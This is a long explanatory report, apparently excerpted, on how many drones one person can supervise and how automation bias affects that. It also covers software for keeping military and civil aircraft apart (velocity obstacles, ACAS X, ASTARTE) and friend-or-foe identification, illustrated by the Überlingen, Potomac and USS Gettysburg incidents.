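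Workload's effect on awareness is less certain than its effect on performance. In the 2004 paper, Cummings reports no significant difference in awareness between levels of workload. She suggests that the questions may not have been sensitive enough to detect one, or that the chat window may have distracted people.

The other studies in the 2007 review give a wide range of numbers:

| Machines supervised | What the person did | Number per person |
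|---|---|---|
| Small reconnaissance drones | Navigation and sensor work, with some automation | One, or two if the automation is reliable |
| Combat drones that propose their own plans | Accepted, rejected or replaced each plan | Four, after tests with up to eight |
| Combat drones attacking air defences | Managed the mission with software support | About five |
| Munitions that search for targets together | Set overall goals | Eight, if the software can coordinate them |
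| Cruise missiles | Chose new targets | Up to 12 |

One person can supervise more aircraft as software takes over the steering and then the navigation, leaving the person to make decisions about the mission. But Cummings, Bruni and colleagues warn that the studies differ in what they count as control and how much they automate. No system in service yet had the coordination that the searching munitions needed.

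More recent work with professional pilots gives a similar range. Xu and colleagues had six experienced drone pilots supervise simulated building inspections with fleets of up to 15 drones. The drones inspected the buildings automatically, and a pilot could take manual control of one at a time. The pilots maintained situation awareness with five to ten drones. With larger fleets, they stopped following the whole operation and reacted to alerts instead. A pilot may still complete an inspection that way, but alerts only help with problems the software can recognise.

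### Accepting what the software proposes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it against other evidence. Checking takes time, so when a decision is urgent and the software is usually right, accepting its answer is often sensible. The danger is that people also accept its wrong answers. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues cite a 2004 laboratory study, also by Cummings, in which people tended to approve a computer's recommendations even though the system was unreliable.

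The experiment with combat drones that proposed their own plans produced more serious errors. The operators became used to accepting proposals that were usually correct, and at higher levels of automation they attacked more objects that were not targets. Operators had to approve each plan, but this requirement did not ensure that they checked it.

Researchers disagree about whether software should wait for approval or act unless a person vetoes it. In experiments by Ruff and colleagues with up to four drones, performance, awareness and trust were better with approval than with a veto. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, operators' capacity fell least when the software acted unless vetoed. One explanation is that approval keeps operators involved but adds a task for every decision, which they can manage only while the workload is moderate. The experiments used different tasks and software,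 so they cannot settle the question.

Training does not remove automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and concludes that cockpit interfaces contribute to the bias even among highly trained pilots. It finds neither philosophy free of risk.

### Why automation leaves the harder cases

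The usual remedy for an overloaded operator is more automation, which looks very effective under the fan-out formula. If software solves nine out of ten of the problems that interrupted the operator, the neglect time in the example rises from 120 seconds to 1,200. At 30 seconds per problem, one person could then supervise 41 drones.

But the remaining problems will probably take longer than 30 seconds each. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), mainly about industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify and leave the rest to the operator, so the operator gets the difficult ones. Operators who rarely do a task by hand lose the skill. They also watch less carefully when almost nothing happens, and when they have to take over, they first have to work out how the situation arose.

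If that takes five minutes, the fan-out in the example falls from 41 to 1,200 ÷ 300 + 1 = 5, the same as before the automation. The operator now has long quiet periods and an occasional emergency instead of frequent small tasks. A person in charge of 41 drones could not keep up even with the average workload.

Cummings and Mitchell's results support part of the argument, since people still failed to notice problems when software did the arming and firing. They also support automation, because those people lost the least capacity. More automation can therefore let a person handle more aircraft on an ordinary day while making an unusual failure harder to deal with. An experiment with seven or 13 events in half an hour can measure the first effect, but its events are too frequent to reveal much about the second.

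### Better displays and explanations

A good display can shorten the time an operator needs to understand a problem. Olsen and Goodrich suggest showing what a person would otherwise have to remember, such as what lies beside or behind a robot whose camera faces forward. They also warn that software which picks the next robot for the operator may lengthen the task, because the operator does not know why that robot needs help. A short explanation with the alert might solve this problem.

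Some of the best evidence for displays comes from civil air traffic control. A solution-space display shows controllers which manoeuvres are safe and lets them choose. One type marks the headings and speeds that would bring the selected aircraft into conflict. Another marks the places on the map where a new turning point would keep it clear of other aircraft. Zou, Lyu and Borst (2026) report in *Solution Space Path Planning* that experiments have found that such displays support controllers effectively. The control centre at Maastricht, which handles upper airspace in north-west Europe, introduced one in 2024.

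The same displays do not necessarily lead to more efficient routes. The type that shows turning points lets a controller add only one point at a time, which can produce a poor route around several aircraft. Zou and colleagues therefore designed software that searches the safe options for a good route with several turns. In tests on a Dutch sector, its fastest version took an average of 3.69 milliseconds per route, quick enough for a controller to try alternatives. They designed the software to be understandable but did not test whether controllers understood it, so the case for explanations is weaker than the case for displays.

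Changing how information is presented does not always help. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, people who saw the schedule as a timeline took about as long to solve a problem as people who read it from a table, although the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a difference. Xu and colleagues first built a three-dimensional map that automatically centred on a selected drone, rotated and followed it. Pilots could take control faster, but they complained of losing sight of the wider mission, so the final version moves the view more gently.

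Near the front, such a display could also mark a manoeuvre as safe when undetected small drones are in the way.

### Pilots with uncrewed wingmen

A fighter pilot who supervises drones has much less attention to spare than an operator at a console. The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed jets, called collaborative combat aircraft, alongside its fighters. Tom's Hardware's *F-22 Raptor pilot successfully demonstrates command of 'wingman' fighter drone* explains that pilots already fly their own aircraft, manage sensors, assess threats and decide when to release weapons. Flying a drone by hand as well would be nearly impossible, so the pilot assigns a task and the drone's software works out how to do it.

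In the fan-out example, a drone that needs 30 seconds of attention in every 150 takes up a fifth of its supervisor's time. The console operator could in theory supervise five such drones, but a pilot who can spare only a fifth of their time could supervise one. To supervise four, the pilot would need drones that each require no more than 30 seconds of attention every ten minutes. A jet flying at 250 m/s would cover more than 140 km between instructions.

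Flight tests have so far concentrated on getting the command link and the software to work. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to control an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone made by General Atomics. According to SlashGear's *Unmanned Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, a vice-president of the company has admitted that managing a tablet while flying and operating weapons is very hard. A test in February 2026 replaced the tablet with a purpose-built pilot interface and software running on the F-22.

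In October 2026 another F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the new combat drones, with broad tactical instructions. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that the drone carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks in real time. Each of these tests paired one pilot with one drone, and the published accounts include no measurements of the pilot's workload or awareness. The tests show that a pilot can command a drone from a fighter, but they provide little evidence of how many drones a pilot can supervise in combat.

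The Air Force nevertheless wants 500 combat-ready drones of this kind by 2032 and a fleet of 1,000 overall. A pilot might then have to direct several at once. In *What it might be like for Air Force fighter pilots to command*, Roza asks how one person would cope with the information from six or more. He quotes Britt Hurst, a former F-15 pilot at an aerospace company that develops software for this purpose. Hurst compares the new role to that of an air battle manager, the officer who assigns aircraft and weapons to tasks during an operation, and doubts that pilots could learn it quickly.

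If pilots cannot keep up, commanders may give the drones more freedom instead of assigning fewer drones to each pilot. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) warns that as combat speeds up, people may come to see human input as a bottleneck and try to reduce it.

### From the laboratory to combat

Laboratory results could underestimate or overestimate how many aircraft a person can supervise in combat. Two features of Cummings and Mitchell's experiment would tend to make the measured capacity too low. Participants had at most two hours of training, while military crews practise for years. The simulation also compressed a mission of several hours into 30 minutes, so events followed one another faster than on a real strike.

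Other differences work in the opposite direction. Participants in a half-hour test know that something will soon happen, whereas a crew on watch may wait for days. The participants were also not under fire or short of sleep, and they had 30 seconds to veto an attack, about twice as long as Patriot missile crews had in the Iraq war.

The fan-out models also assume that the aircraft are alike and that each runs into trouble independently of the others. In combat, one burst of jamming can affect every drone in an area. If all five drones in the example need 30 seconds of attention at once, the operator doesn't get to the last one for two minutes. During that time, the operator may be the only person who could tell a nearby helicopter crew where that drone is going.

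## How software keeps aircraft apart

Software can separate aircraft when staff plan a flight, during the flight, and in the last seconds before a collision would occur. Each later stage catches some of the mistakes from the one before, but with less time to correct them.

| Stage | Time before a possible collision | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Hours to minutes | Compares planned routes and proposes alternatives |
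| In-flight adjustment | Minutes to about half a minute | Predicts conflicts and changes course, height or speed |
| Collision avoidance | About half a minute or less | Orders or flies an escape manoeuvre |

The times are approximate and are shorter for small, slow drones. Planning software has the whole route but only estimates of winds and delays. Collision avoidance software usually has only the other aircraft's present position and movement, not its route. At every stage, the software depends on knowing where the aircraft are, on messages getting through, and on other traffic behaving predictably. Jamming and enemy aircraft can undermine all three.

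### Checking routes before take-off

Planners can represent a flight as a series of blocks of airspace, each with edges, a floor, a ceiling, and start and end times. Two flights conflict only if their blocks overlap on the map, in height and in time. Suppose a helicopter has a corridor from 200 to 400 feet between 10:00 and 10:10, and the corridor crosses a drone zone that is open up to 300 feet from 10:05. The two overlap for five minutes in a layer 100 feet deep. To remove the overlap, the planner can open the zone later, raise the helicopter or move the corridor.

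A computer can make such comparisons for all 19,900 pairs of 200 flights in a fraction of a second. Getting every flight into the system and allowing for delays are harder. A helicopter that flies at 60 m/s and may be two minutes early or late could be 7 km ahead of or behind its planned position, so the planner has to reserve all the air in between.

DARPA's Air Space Total Awareness for Rapid Tactical Execution (ASTARTE) programme is an attempt to automate this work over an Army division. In DARPA's *Real-time Airspace Awareness and De-confliction for Future Battles* (2020), the programme's manager described existing airspace control as largely manual, with fairly static corridors and coordination by voice. ASTARTE was meant to predict clashes, propose solutions with a risk level for each, and direct a network of cheap sensors to track aircraft and weapons, including the enemy's. The services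 would receive the results on their existing command systems.

The first tests were modest. Shephard Media's *US battle labs assess AI-based programme for airspace deconfliction* quotes the Air Force as counting one, a test of the connection, a success because Fort Leavenworth in Kansas received all the friendly tracks sent from Nellis in Nevada. In late 2022 the developers tried route planning in a simulated battle at Fort Leavenworth. According to DARPA (2023), the Army's planning software sent requests with start and end points, heights and times, and a planner built by Raytheon returned complete routes that avoided enemy fire and friendly shells, missiles and aircraft. The planner produced complex alternatives in seconds.

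A later experiment at Nellis combined simulated data with live data from Red Flag, a large air combat exercise. *Air Force, Army Battle Labs work with DARPA on ASTARTE* (U.S. Air Force) describes soldiers and air battle managers using the software in a mock control centre. They relied much less on the older systems than in previous tests and reported a better understanding of how the software worked. The developers had improved the interface and the training, and had tried to make the software's reasoning more visible. Raytheon's parent company, RTX (2025), reports another demonstration, part live and part simulated, at Fort Irwin in California, where operators used ASTARTE's proposals to resolve airspace conflicts between artillery, aeroplanes and attack helicopters.

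The Air Force account mentions a strategy for handing ASTARTE over to the services, but RTX announced no order or introduction date. None of these accounts gives the number of clashes the software missed or how often operators rejected its proposals. The later accounts also do not mention the sensor network, which was meant to deal with aircraft that file no route. All the accounts come from organisations with a stake in the programme. They are good evidence that software can plan routes quickly and exchange data with existing command systems, but it is still unclear whether its routes are safer than those of an experienced airspace cell.

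The Department of War is trying to automate approvals for drone flights around US military bases. McNabb (2026) reports in *FAA and DoD Are Building the Rules for Drones* that John Sawyer, an industry representative speaking for the department, said at a panel that it was replacing manual coordination with automated deconfliction before flight. Operators would share their planned flights and live positions with a central system instead of sending emails, and software would approve flights where appropriate. The system, CLUE (Collaborative Low-Altitude UAS Aircraft System Integration Effort), links airport towers, base operators, drone traffic management and counter-drone defences.

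The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US civil air traffic control, shares test results with the department, and the military systems use the same data standards as civil drone traffic. The agencies have not settled who may see which flight plans, which is difficult when a plan reveals a military mission. The panel gave no figures for approval times or errors. Automated approval suits a home base, where most operators want permission to fly, but at the front, the drones that most worry a helicopter crew may belong to an enemy who won't request it.

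### Predicting the closest approach

Once aircraft are flying, software can predict how close two of them will come from their present positions and speeds. Let **r** be the position of the other aircraft relative to one's own, and **v** its velocity relative to one's own. If both hold their course and speed, they will be closest at time

t = −(**r** · **v**) ÷ |**v**|²

The dot product **r** · **v** is the product of the two forward components plus the product of the two sideways components. It is negative while the aircraft are approaching, so the minus sign makes t positive. A negative t means they have already passed.

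An aircraft 10 km ahead and 1 km to the right is closing at 500 m/s along a parallel line. In metres and seconds, **r** is (10,000, 1,000) and **v** is (−500, 0). The dot product is −5,000,000 and |**v**|² is 250,000, so t is 20 seconds. In that time the 10 km gap closes and the other aircraft passes 1 km to the right.

Whether this counts as a conflict depends on the minimum distance. If that distance is 1.2 km, the aircraft will breach it in 18.7 seconds, slightly before they are closest. The software raises an alert if the breach falls within its look-ahead time.

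Suppose each aircraft is flying at 250 m/s, and one pilot turns 5 degrees away from the other. The turn adds a sideways speed of 250 × sin 5°, or about 22 m/s. Over 20 seconds, that increases their closest distance by about 440 m, from 1 km to 1.44 km, which resolves the conflict. A 5-degree turn the wrong way would bring them within about 560 m of each other. If the pilot waits until 10 seconds remain, the same turn away adds only about 220 m, and adding 440 m takes a turn of about 10 degrees.

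Errors grow over time in the same way. If the software's estimate of the other aircraft's sideways speed is off by 1 m/s, the predicted position will be off by 20 m after 20 seconds and 90 m after 90 seconds. For many small drones, 90 m is more than the minimum separation distance.

Repeated checks help with random errors. Rahman and colleagues considered two drones on course to pass 45 m apart, just inside a minimum of 50 m, with positions accurate to about 30 m. The chance that the software would fail to detect the conflict before the breach was 0.319% with a look-ahead of 5 seconds and 0.025% with 7 seconds. However, the calculation treats the error in each position report as independent of the one before. A satellite navigation error can last for minutes, so repeated checks may all give the same wrong answer.

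### Finding a safe manoeuvre

One common way to respond to a conflict alert is to map every velocity that would lead to a conflict, a region called the velocity obstacle, and choose a velocity outside it. To construct the region, engineers draw a circle around the other aircraft, with the minimum allowed distance as its radius, and two lines from the aircraft being steered that just touch the circle on either side. These lines form a cone, and any relative velocity that points inside it will lead into the circle. Adding the other aircraft's velocity to each velocity in the cone gives the set of forbidden velocities for the aircraft being steered.

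In the example, the lines lie 6.9 degrees either side of the direction to the other aircraft. The relative velocity is 5.7 degrees off that direction, so it lies just inside the cone. A turn of about 2.3 degrees would move it out of the cone, and the aircraft would then pass 1.2 km apart. The method extends easily to several aircraft, because each adds a cone and the pilot or software looks for a velocity outside all of them. In dense traffic, the cones may cover every velocity the aircraft can reach.

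The smallest safe change is efficient but leaves no margin for error. Rahman and colleagues compared it with the Modified Voltage Potential method, which pushes the aircraft further apart at their closest point. The difference was greatest when two drones flew at the same speed on nearly parallel courses, because their relative velocity was small and errors could easily change its direction. With courses 2 degrees apart and errors in position, one second later the drones were still on course to pass within 50 m of each other after 99.0% of the smallest-change manoeuvres, compared with 48.4% of the Modified Voltage Potential manoeuvres. When the courses differed by 30 degrees, both methods succeeded every time.

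The smallest-change method also had trouble when drones were heading almost exactly for each other. A small position error could move the apparent passing point from one side to the other, so the software might turn a drone left and, a second later, right. A firmer first turn makes such reversals less likely because it settles on which side the drones will pass. Helicopter pilots and drones flying the same way up a valley, a plausible military case, should not rely on the smallest possible correction.

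Velocity obstacles deal with the next manoeuvre. If the solution has to hold for several minutes, software can search through combinations of manoeuvres and test each one, but the number of combinations can be very large. With headings in steps of 5 degrees and 20 flight levels, one aircraft has 1,440 options and two aircraft have more than two million combinations. Replacing the headings with three parallel lanes along each aircraft's route reduces the total for two aircraft to 3,600.

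*A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (Kent, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent Mallard, a program meant to control civil aircraft. Mallard uses lanes of this kind, with side lanes 3.5 nautical miles either side of the route. It first gives each aircraft its most efficient path and simulates the next hour of traffic. When it predicts a conflict, it tries a standard solution, such as moving both aircraft to their left-hand lanes, and simulates all the traffic again. If the change causes a new conflict, Mallard tries to solve that one too, or undoes the change and tries another. It issues instructions only when it has found a plan that is safe for every aircraft.

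The simulations include different winds, slow pilot responses, and 15 minutes without communications while every aircraft follows its last instruction. A military planner would want the same test for drones that lose their links. Mallard's results are still preliminary. Kent and colleagues report walkthroughs with UK controllers and successful tests in simplified scenarios, but no failure rate. Mallard's search is also manageable only because aircraft keep to known lanes, which many military drones do not.

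### Software that learns to avoid traffic

Designers can also let software learn from simulated traffic. Learned rules can be fast and handle situations nobody wrote a rule for, but it is hard to show that they are safe.

In *Decentralized Autonomous Traffic Management through Corridor Networks*, Aloor, Govada and Balakrishnan (2026) trained simulated aircraft by trial and error, five at a time in a single corridor. They then put up to 40 aircraft into a network of 18 corridors without further training. Each aircraft chose its own speed and turns from what it could observe nearby, with no central controller. Between 97% and 99% reached their exits, and the network handled about 14 aircraft a minute at its peak, against a theoretical maximum of 15.

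The aircraft were closer than the 150 m minimum for 3.3% to 4.2% of the time, or roughly five seconds in a flight of about two minutes. With two merging points in a row, the figure reached 5.8%. Aloor and colleagues see the learned behaviour as a way to organise traffic, with a separate safety system to step in when two aircraft get too close. The results are encouraging for that purpose, but the simulation had no wind, position errors or lost communications, so the safety system would have more to do in practice.

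Sharifi, Zongo and Wei (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Cooperative Tactical Deconfliction of Small Unmanned*, trained a language model to keep drones apart. A language model seems an unlikely choice for this, since it produces text one piece at a time and its answers can change with the wording of the question. The researchers wrote rules for drones on merging and crossing routes, ran them in a simulator, and converted more than 38,000 situations into written descriptions with the correct action (accelerate, hold speed or slow down). They then fine-tuned an open model with seven billion parameters on these examples, meaning they trained it further for this one task.

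Before fine-tuning, the model chose the action given by the rules in 27% of test cases. Training on the correct answers raised this to 88%. A second method, which rewarded the better answers among several attempts, reached only 53%.

The results in simulated flight were much less reassuring. Ten drones controlled by the fine-tuned model shared the air with drones that followed the rules. In the three traffic patterns, 77%, 62% and 52% of the fine-tuned model's drones finished without a near-collision, compared with 5% to 20% for the original model. Sharifi and colleagues ran each pattern only ten times, so the percentages are uncertain, but even the best is far too low for real aircraft. A drone makes many decisions in one flight, and one wrong choice at a merging point can cause a near-collision.

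Speed was another problem. The original model needed about 0.2 seconds per drone for a short answer, so one computer serving ten drones would need about two seconds for each round of decisions. The faster type of drone could cover 90 m in that time. Putting a computer on each drone would avoid the queue, but the rules that supplied the correct answers need far less computing power than the language model. Sharifi and colleagues leave a full comparison with rule-based software to future work and conclude that language models cannot yet replace established methods. In Zongo and Wei's simulation of up to 60 electric air taxis, no aircraft using conventional avoidance software came close to colliding. The language model has not approached that standard, although the comparison is rough because the aircraft and distances were different.

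### The last seconds

Airliners carry a separate system, currently TCAS II, for conflicts that planning and controllers have failed to resolve. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft and times the replies to measure their distance. It first gives a traffic advisory, a spoken warning that helps the crew look for the other aircraft. If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, an order to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two systems coordinate by radio so that one crew climbs while the other descends.

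The FAA developed ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, with MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. It replaces most of the handwritten rules in TCAS with a table that a computer calculates before the system flies. For vertical manoeuvres, the engineers describe an encounter by the difference in height, both aircraft's vertical speeds, the time until they pass, and any order already given. They then assign each outcome a penalty, which is small for an order to the crew, larger for reversing an earlier order, and extremely large for a collision.

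The computer works backwards one second at a time from the moment of closest approach, when it is clear whether the aircraft have collided. For every combination of heights and speeds, it calculates the average penalty for each possible order, allowing for slow pilots and unexpected movements by the other aircraft. In flight, ACAS X estimates the current situation about once a second, looks up the penalties and chooses the order with the lowest one.

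A simplified example shows why the system sometimes gives no order. Suppose a collision carries a penalty of 10,000 points and an order carries a penalty of 20. If the chance of a collision is 1% without an order and 0.1% with a climb, the average penalty is 100 points for doing nothing and 30 for climbing, so the system orders a climb. If the chances are 0.2% and 0.02%, the average penalty is 20 points for doing nothing and 22 for climbing, so the system waits. Engineers can test such a table in millions of simulated encounters. But the table is calculated for a particular model of how other aircraft move, and a drone that dives at its target may not fit that model.

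A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, can order turns as well as climbs and descents. In *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS*, Rorie and Smith report on 33 test encounters between two crewed helicopters in October 2023. In 12 of them, the helicopter was meant to follow the avoidance orders automatically. The pilots never overrode an order and mostly rated the system well, but they judged several orders unacceptable. The system also gave no spoken alert when an order at low speed required them to accelerate.

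These were favourable conditions. The helicopters flew between 1,500 and 3,000 feet over water, the intruder broadcast its position, and the planned paths kept them apart even if nobody reacted. In an earlier simulator study, pilots overrode the system fairly often, and one of their main reasons was that the ground was too close.

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), in service on F-16s since 2014, automatically steers a jet away from the ground rather than from other aircraft. It continually calculates the path the jet would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard at that moment, and compares this path with a stored map of the terrain. The system takes control only when the jet is about to run out of room for this maneuver. It then rolls the wings level, pulls up at about 5 g, and hands control back to the pilot once the jet is safe.

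Auto GCAS acts late by design because fighter pilots often fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interrupting them. In 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and Auto GCAS pulled his F-16 out of the dive. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

Ground-collision avoidance succeeds partly because the ground does not move. The Air Force has also tested a system for avoiding other aircraft, in which jets exchange their planned escape paths by data link. This requires both aircraft to have compatible equipment and a working link, which avoiding the ground does not.

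### Opposite orders at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a DHL cargo Boeing collided above Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS and were flying at 36,000 feet. The controller in Zurich was alone at two workstations while technicians worked on the radar and telephone systems. He noticed the conflict late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend.

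Seven seconds later, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Tupolev's crew had already begun to descend, and the controller repeated his instruction to do so. The Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft were now descending as their paths converged. The Boeing's crew reported their TCAS descent 13 seconds before the impact, but the controller was busy with another aircraft, and his radar display did not show TCAS orders.

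Both crews could have avoided the accident by following the controller, or by following TCAS. The German investigators found that the rules did not make clear enough which one to obey. Parts of the Tupolev crew's manuals could be read as putting the controller first. International rules now require pilots to follow a TCAS order even when a controller contradicts it. Later TCAS software is also better at reversing its orders when one aircraft moves the wrong way.

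The same problem can arise when a battle manager directs a drone that also has avoidance software. If the software turns the drone left while its operator orders it right, somebody must have decided beforehand which instruction takes priority. The battle manager also needs to see the automatic manoeuvre as it happens. Otherwise they may base the next order on a turn the drone never made.

### Too low for an escape order

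Collision avoidance is weakest at the heights where helicopters and small drones meet. On 29 January 2025, an American Eagle regional jet approaching Washington's Reagan National Airport collided with a US Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet's TCAS gave a spoken traffic warning about 19 seconds before the collision, but it gave no escape order because TCAS suppresses these in a descending aircraft below about 900 feet.

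The limit is sensible because, without it, an order to descend could fly an aircraft into the ground, and normal traffic near an airport would cause many needless alerts. But the limit left the jet's crew with a warning and no instruction while they were landing at night. The Black Hawk had no TCAS and was not using ADS-B, which regularly broadcasts an aircraft's satellite-derived position. The jet could still detect it because its transponder answered the jet's queries.

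Earlier safeguards had also failed. The helicopter's crew had told the controller that they could see the traffic and would keep clear of it, but they were probably looking at another aircraft. The published helicopter route had a ceiling of 200 feet, and the Black Hawk was at about 280. Even if it had kept to the ceiling, the route's design allowed as little as 75 feet between a helicopter and a jet approaching that runway.

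The US National Transportation Safety Board found that altimeters in helicopters of this type could read around 100 feet too low, so the error could be larger than the gap. The board completed its investigation in January 2026 and named the placement of the route so close to the approach path as one of the causes.

Armies want to divide low airspace into narrow layers, such as a drone zone up to 300 feet with a helicopter route just above it. Drones and helicopters both have height errors, so they may be closer than planned, and TCAS will not order either of them to escape. ACAS Xr can take terrain and obstacles into account, which should help helicopters, but the tests over Long Island Sound do not show how well it works at 300 feet above trees with a dozen drones nearby.

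### When positions are wrong or messages stop

Jamming can drown out satellite navigation, the links that carry positions and instructions, or both. A drone that loses satellite navigation can still receive an instruction to turn but may be unable to determine where it is. When a drone loses its link, it can't report its position, even if it can still determine it exactly. A drone flying at 15 m/s that last reported 10 seconds ago could be anywhere within 150 m of the position it reported.

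Spoofing, which means transmitting false navigation signals, is harder to notice than jamming. A simple spoofer can make every receiver in range report the same position. Ten drones spread over a valley would then appear on top of one another, and the software would calculate 45 false conflicts. A helicopter with a better navigation system might appear clear of all of them. False signals have also sent drones across national borders.

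Repeating the calculation does not help if every input has the same error. The software needs another source, such as a radar, a camera, or the timing of a transponder reply. TCAS measures distance from that timing, so it can work without GPS as long as the other aircraft's transponder replies. Even friendly aircraft may not reply, because small drones often have no transponder and crews near the front may switch theirs off to keep the enemy from detecting the transmission.

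Planned separation degrades more slowly. A height band still works without a link, and a barometric altimeter needs no satellite signal, although the Washington collision shows how inaccurate a measured height can be. A corridor helps less when drones can no longer tell whether they are inside it. Planners can leave wider gaps, but then fewer aircraft fit in the same airspace. They can also give each drone a lost-link route and check it for conflicts before take-off, much as Mallard does with its 15 minutes of silence.

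Enemy aircraft are a different problem because they may manoeuvre to get closer. Velocity obstacle methods assume that the other aircraft holds its course, at least until the next update, and methods that have both aircraft take avoiding action assume that it will turn away. If an attack drone follows a helicopter, the software can recalculate every second and still run out of time or room. The crew then needs a way to defend itself, and a better deconfliction program would be little help.

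### Separation does not establish identity

Software can keep two aircraft apart without anyone knowing whose they are. In the closest-approach calculation, **r** and **v** do not depend on whether a drone is friendly, enemy or a lost civilian one. Staying clear of other aircraft or keeping to a corridor does not prove that an aircraft is friendly, because an enemy can do both. An automatically approved flight plan shows that somebody asked to use a block of airspace at a certain time, but a controller still needs evidence that the drone now in that block is the one in the plan.

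Avoiding a collision can make a drone harder to identify, because air defenders rely partly on agreed routes to recognise friendly aircraft. If software turns a drone off its agreed route to avoid a helicopter, a nearby missile crew may see an unidentified aircraft that has left the route and turned towards them.

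## Telling friend from foe in crowded air

A missile crew that sees an unidentified aircraft turn towards it will usually send an IFF query. If no reply comes, the crew still doesn't know whether the aircraft is hostile, because friendly aircraft fail to answer for many reasons and the display looks the same whatever the reason.

### Why silence proves little

Mode 5 works like a password that keeps changing. Only a transponder loaded with the right key can produce a valid reply. The main risk with a reply is that the software attaches it to the wrong track when two aircraft are close together.

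Six steps have to work before a friendly aircraft shows up as friendly. The interrogator has to transmit, and the query has to reach the aircraft's antenna, which a banked wing can block. The transponder has to be switched on with the right key. Its reply has to get back without overlapping another aircraft's, the receiver has to decode it, and the software has to attach it to the right track. If each step works 99% of the time and the failures are independent, the reply reaches the operator only 94% of the time. The operator sees the same missing reply when the target is an enemy missile, when a friendly aircraft's transponder is broken, and when the ship's own computer has a fault. An airliner doesn't reply to Mode 5 queries either, although it answers civil ones.

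Suppose a ship tracks 100 aircraft, of which 95 are friendly and 5 are hostile, and the hostile ones never answer. Then:

share of silent tracks that are hostile = hostile tracks ÷ (hostile tracks + silent friendly tracks)

| Friends that answer | Silent friends, on average | Silent tracks that are hostile |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.9 | 72% |
| 94% | 5.7 | 47% |
| 80% | 19 | 21% |
| None | 95 | 5% |

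The last row describes a ship whose own interrogator or display has failed. A silent track is then only as likely to be hostile as any track picked at random.

A crew that knows only 80% of friends are answering can allow for that and look for other evidence. The greatest danger comes when the rate has fallen to 80% and the crew still believes it is 98%. The crew then thinks nearly three-quarters of silent tracks are hostile, when almost four in five are friends. If it fired at all of them, it would hit 19 friends instead of the two it expected.

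The crew's one clue would be a rise in the number of silent tracks from about seven to 24. But a crew expecting an attack could easily mistake the extra tracks for a bigger attack.

Small drones make silence even weaker evidence that a track is hostile. If 100 friendly drones without transponders join the 100 aircraft in the example, the share of silent tracks that are hostile falls from 72% to under 5%, even though the crewed aircraft answer as reliably as before. Silence is almost no help in identifying a slow track at treetop height, but it is still useful evidence about a fast jet because nearly all friendly jets carry a transponder.

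### Combining tracks from several sensors

Crews therefore compare IFF with radar, Link 16 and other sources. Software first has to work out which reports concern the same aircraft. It compares positions, courses and speeds, and merges reports that are close enough.

If two sources each have a typical error of 100 m in one direction, their reports of the same aircraft typically differ by about 141 m. The software might accept differences of up to three times that, or about 420 m. Averaging the two reports reduces the typical error to about 71 m.

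An aircraft flying at 250 m/s covers a kilometre in four seconds. If its position report arrives four seconds late and the software does not correct for the delay, the report will not match the radar's. The display then shows the same aircraft twice, once as a friendly aircraft with no radar contact and once, a kilometre away, as an unidentified one. Letting the software match reports that are farther apart would fix this, but in crowded air it would also merge reports from different aircraft, and could give an enemy drone a friendly aircraft's identity.

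The software also stores an identity with the track, not the aircraft. If the radar loses an aircraft and finds it again, the software may open a new track marked "unknown", and an operator has to identify the aircraft from scratch.

Once the reports are matched, Bayes' rule combines them. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds that a track is hostile by the rate at which hostile tracks produce that evidence, divided by the rate at which friendly tracks do. The odds in the example start at 5 to 95. If 98% of friends answer IFF, silence is 50 times as common among hostile tracks, so the odds become 250 to 95, which is the 72% in the table. If 90% of friends also appear on Link 16 and no enemy does, a track that doesn't answer IFF and is missing from Link 16 is 96% likely to be hostile.

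That last step holds only if the two systems fail independently. If a single computer fault instead blocks both the IFF replies and the Link 16 reports of one in five friendly aircraft, a track missing from both systems is only 21% likely to be hostile. A crew unaware of the fault would treat the two missing signals as independent evidence and be 96% sure the track was hostile.

A signal that an enemy is unlikely to produce is stronger evidence than several missing signals. Suppose a sensor recognises a friendly fighter's radar on 60% of returning jets and mistakenly reports one on 1% of missiles. A single detection would cut the chance that a silent track is hostile from 72% to about 4%.

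### The night the USS Gettysburg fired on its own jets

Early on 22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F Super Hornet from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman over the Red Sea. The cruiser was in charge of air defence for the carrier's strike group, which was fighting the Houthis, the Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Navy released a 152-page investigation in December 2025, with names and many of its conclusions blacked out.

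The strike group launched its first attack on Houthi targets at about 5 p.m. GMT (8 p.m. local time) on 21 December, according to the investigation's timeline in Marine Corps Times. Link 16 failed at about 6 p.m. GMT and came back just after 9. The Houthis retaliated with drones and anti-ship cruise missiles sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. A US official told The War Zone, in *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, that the group shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones, and had reports of more drones in the air. Commanders switched some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to voice concern.

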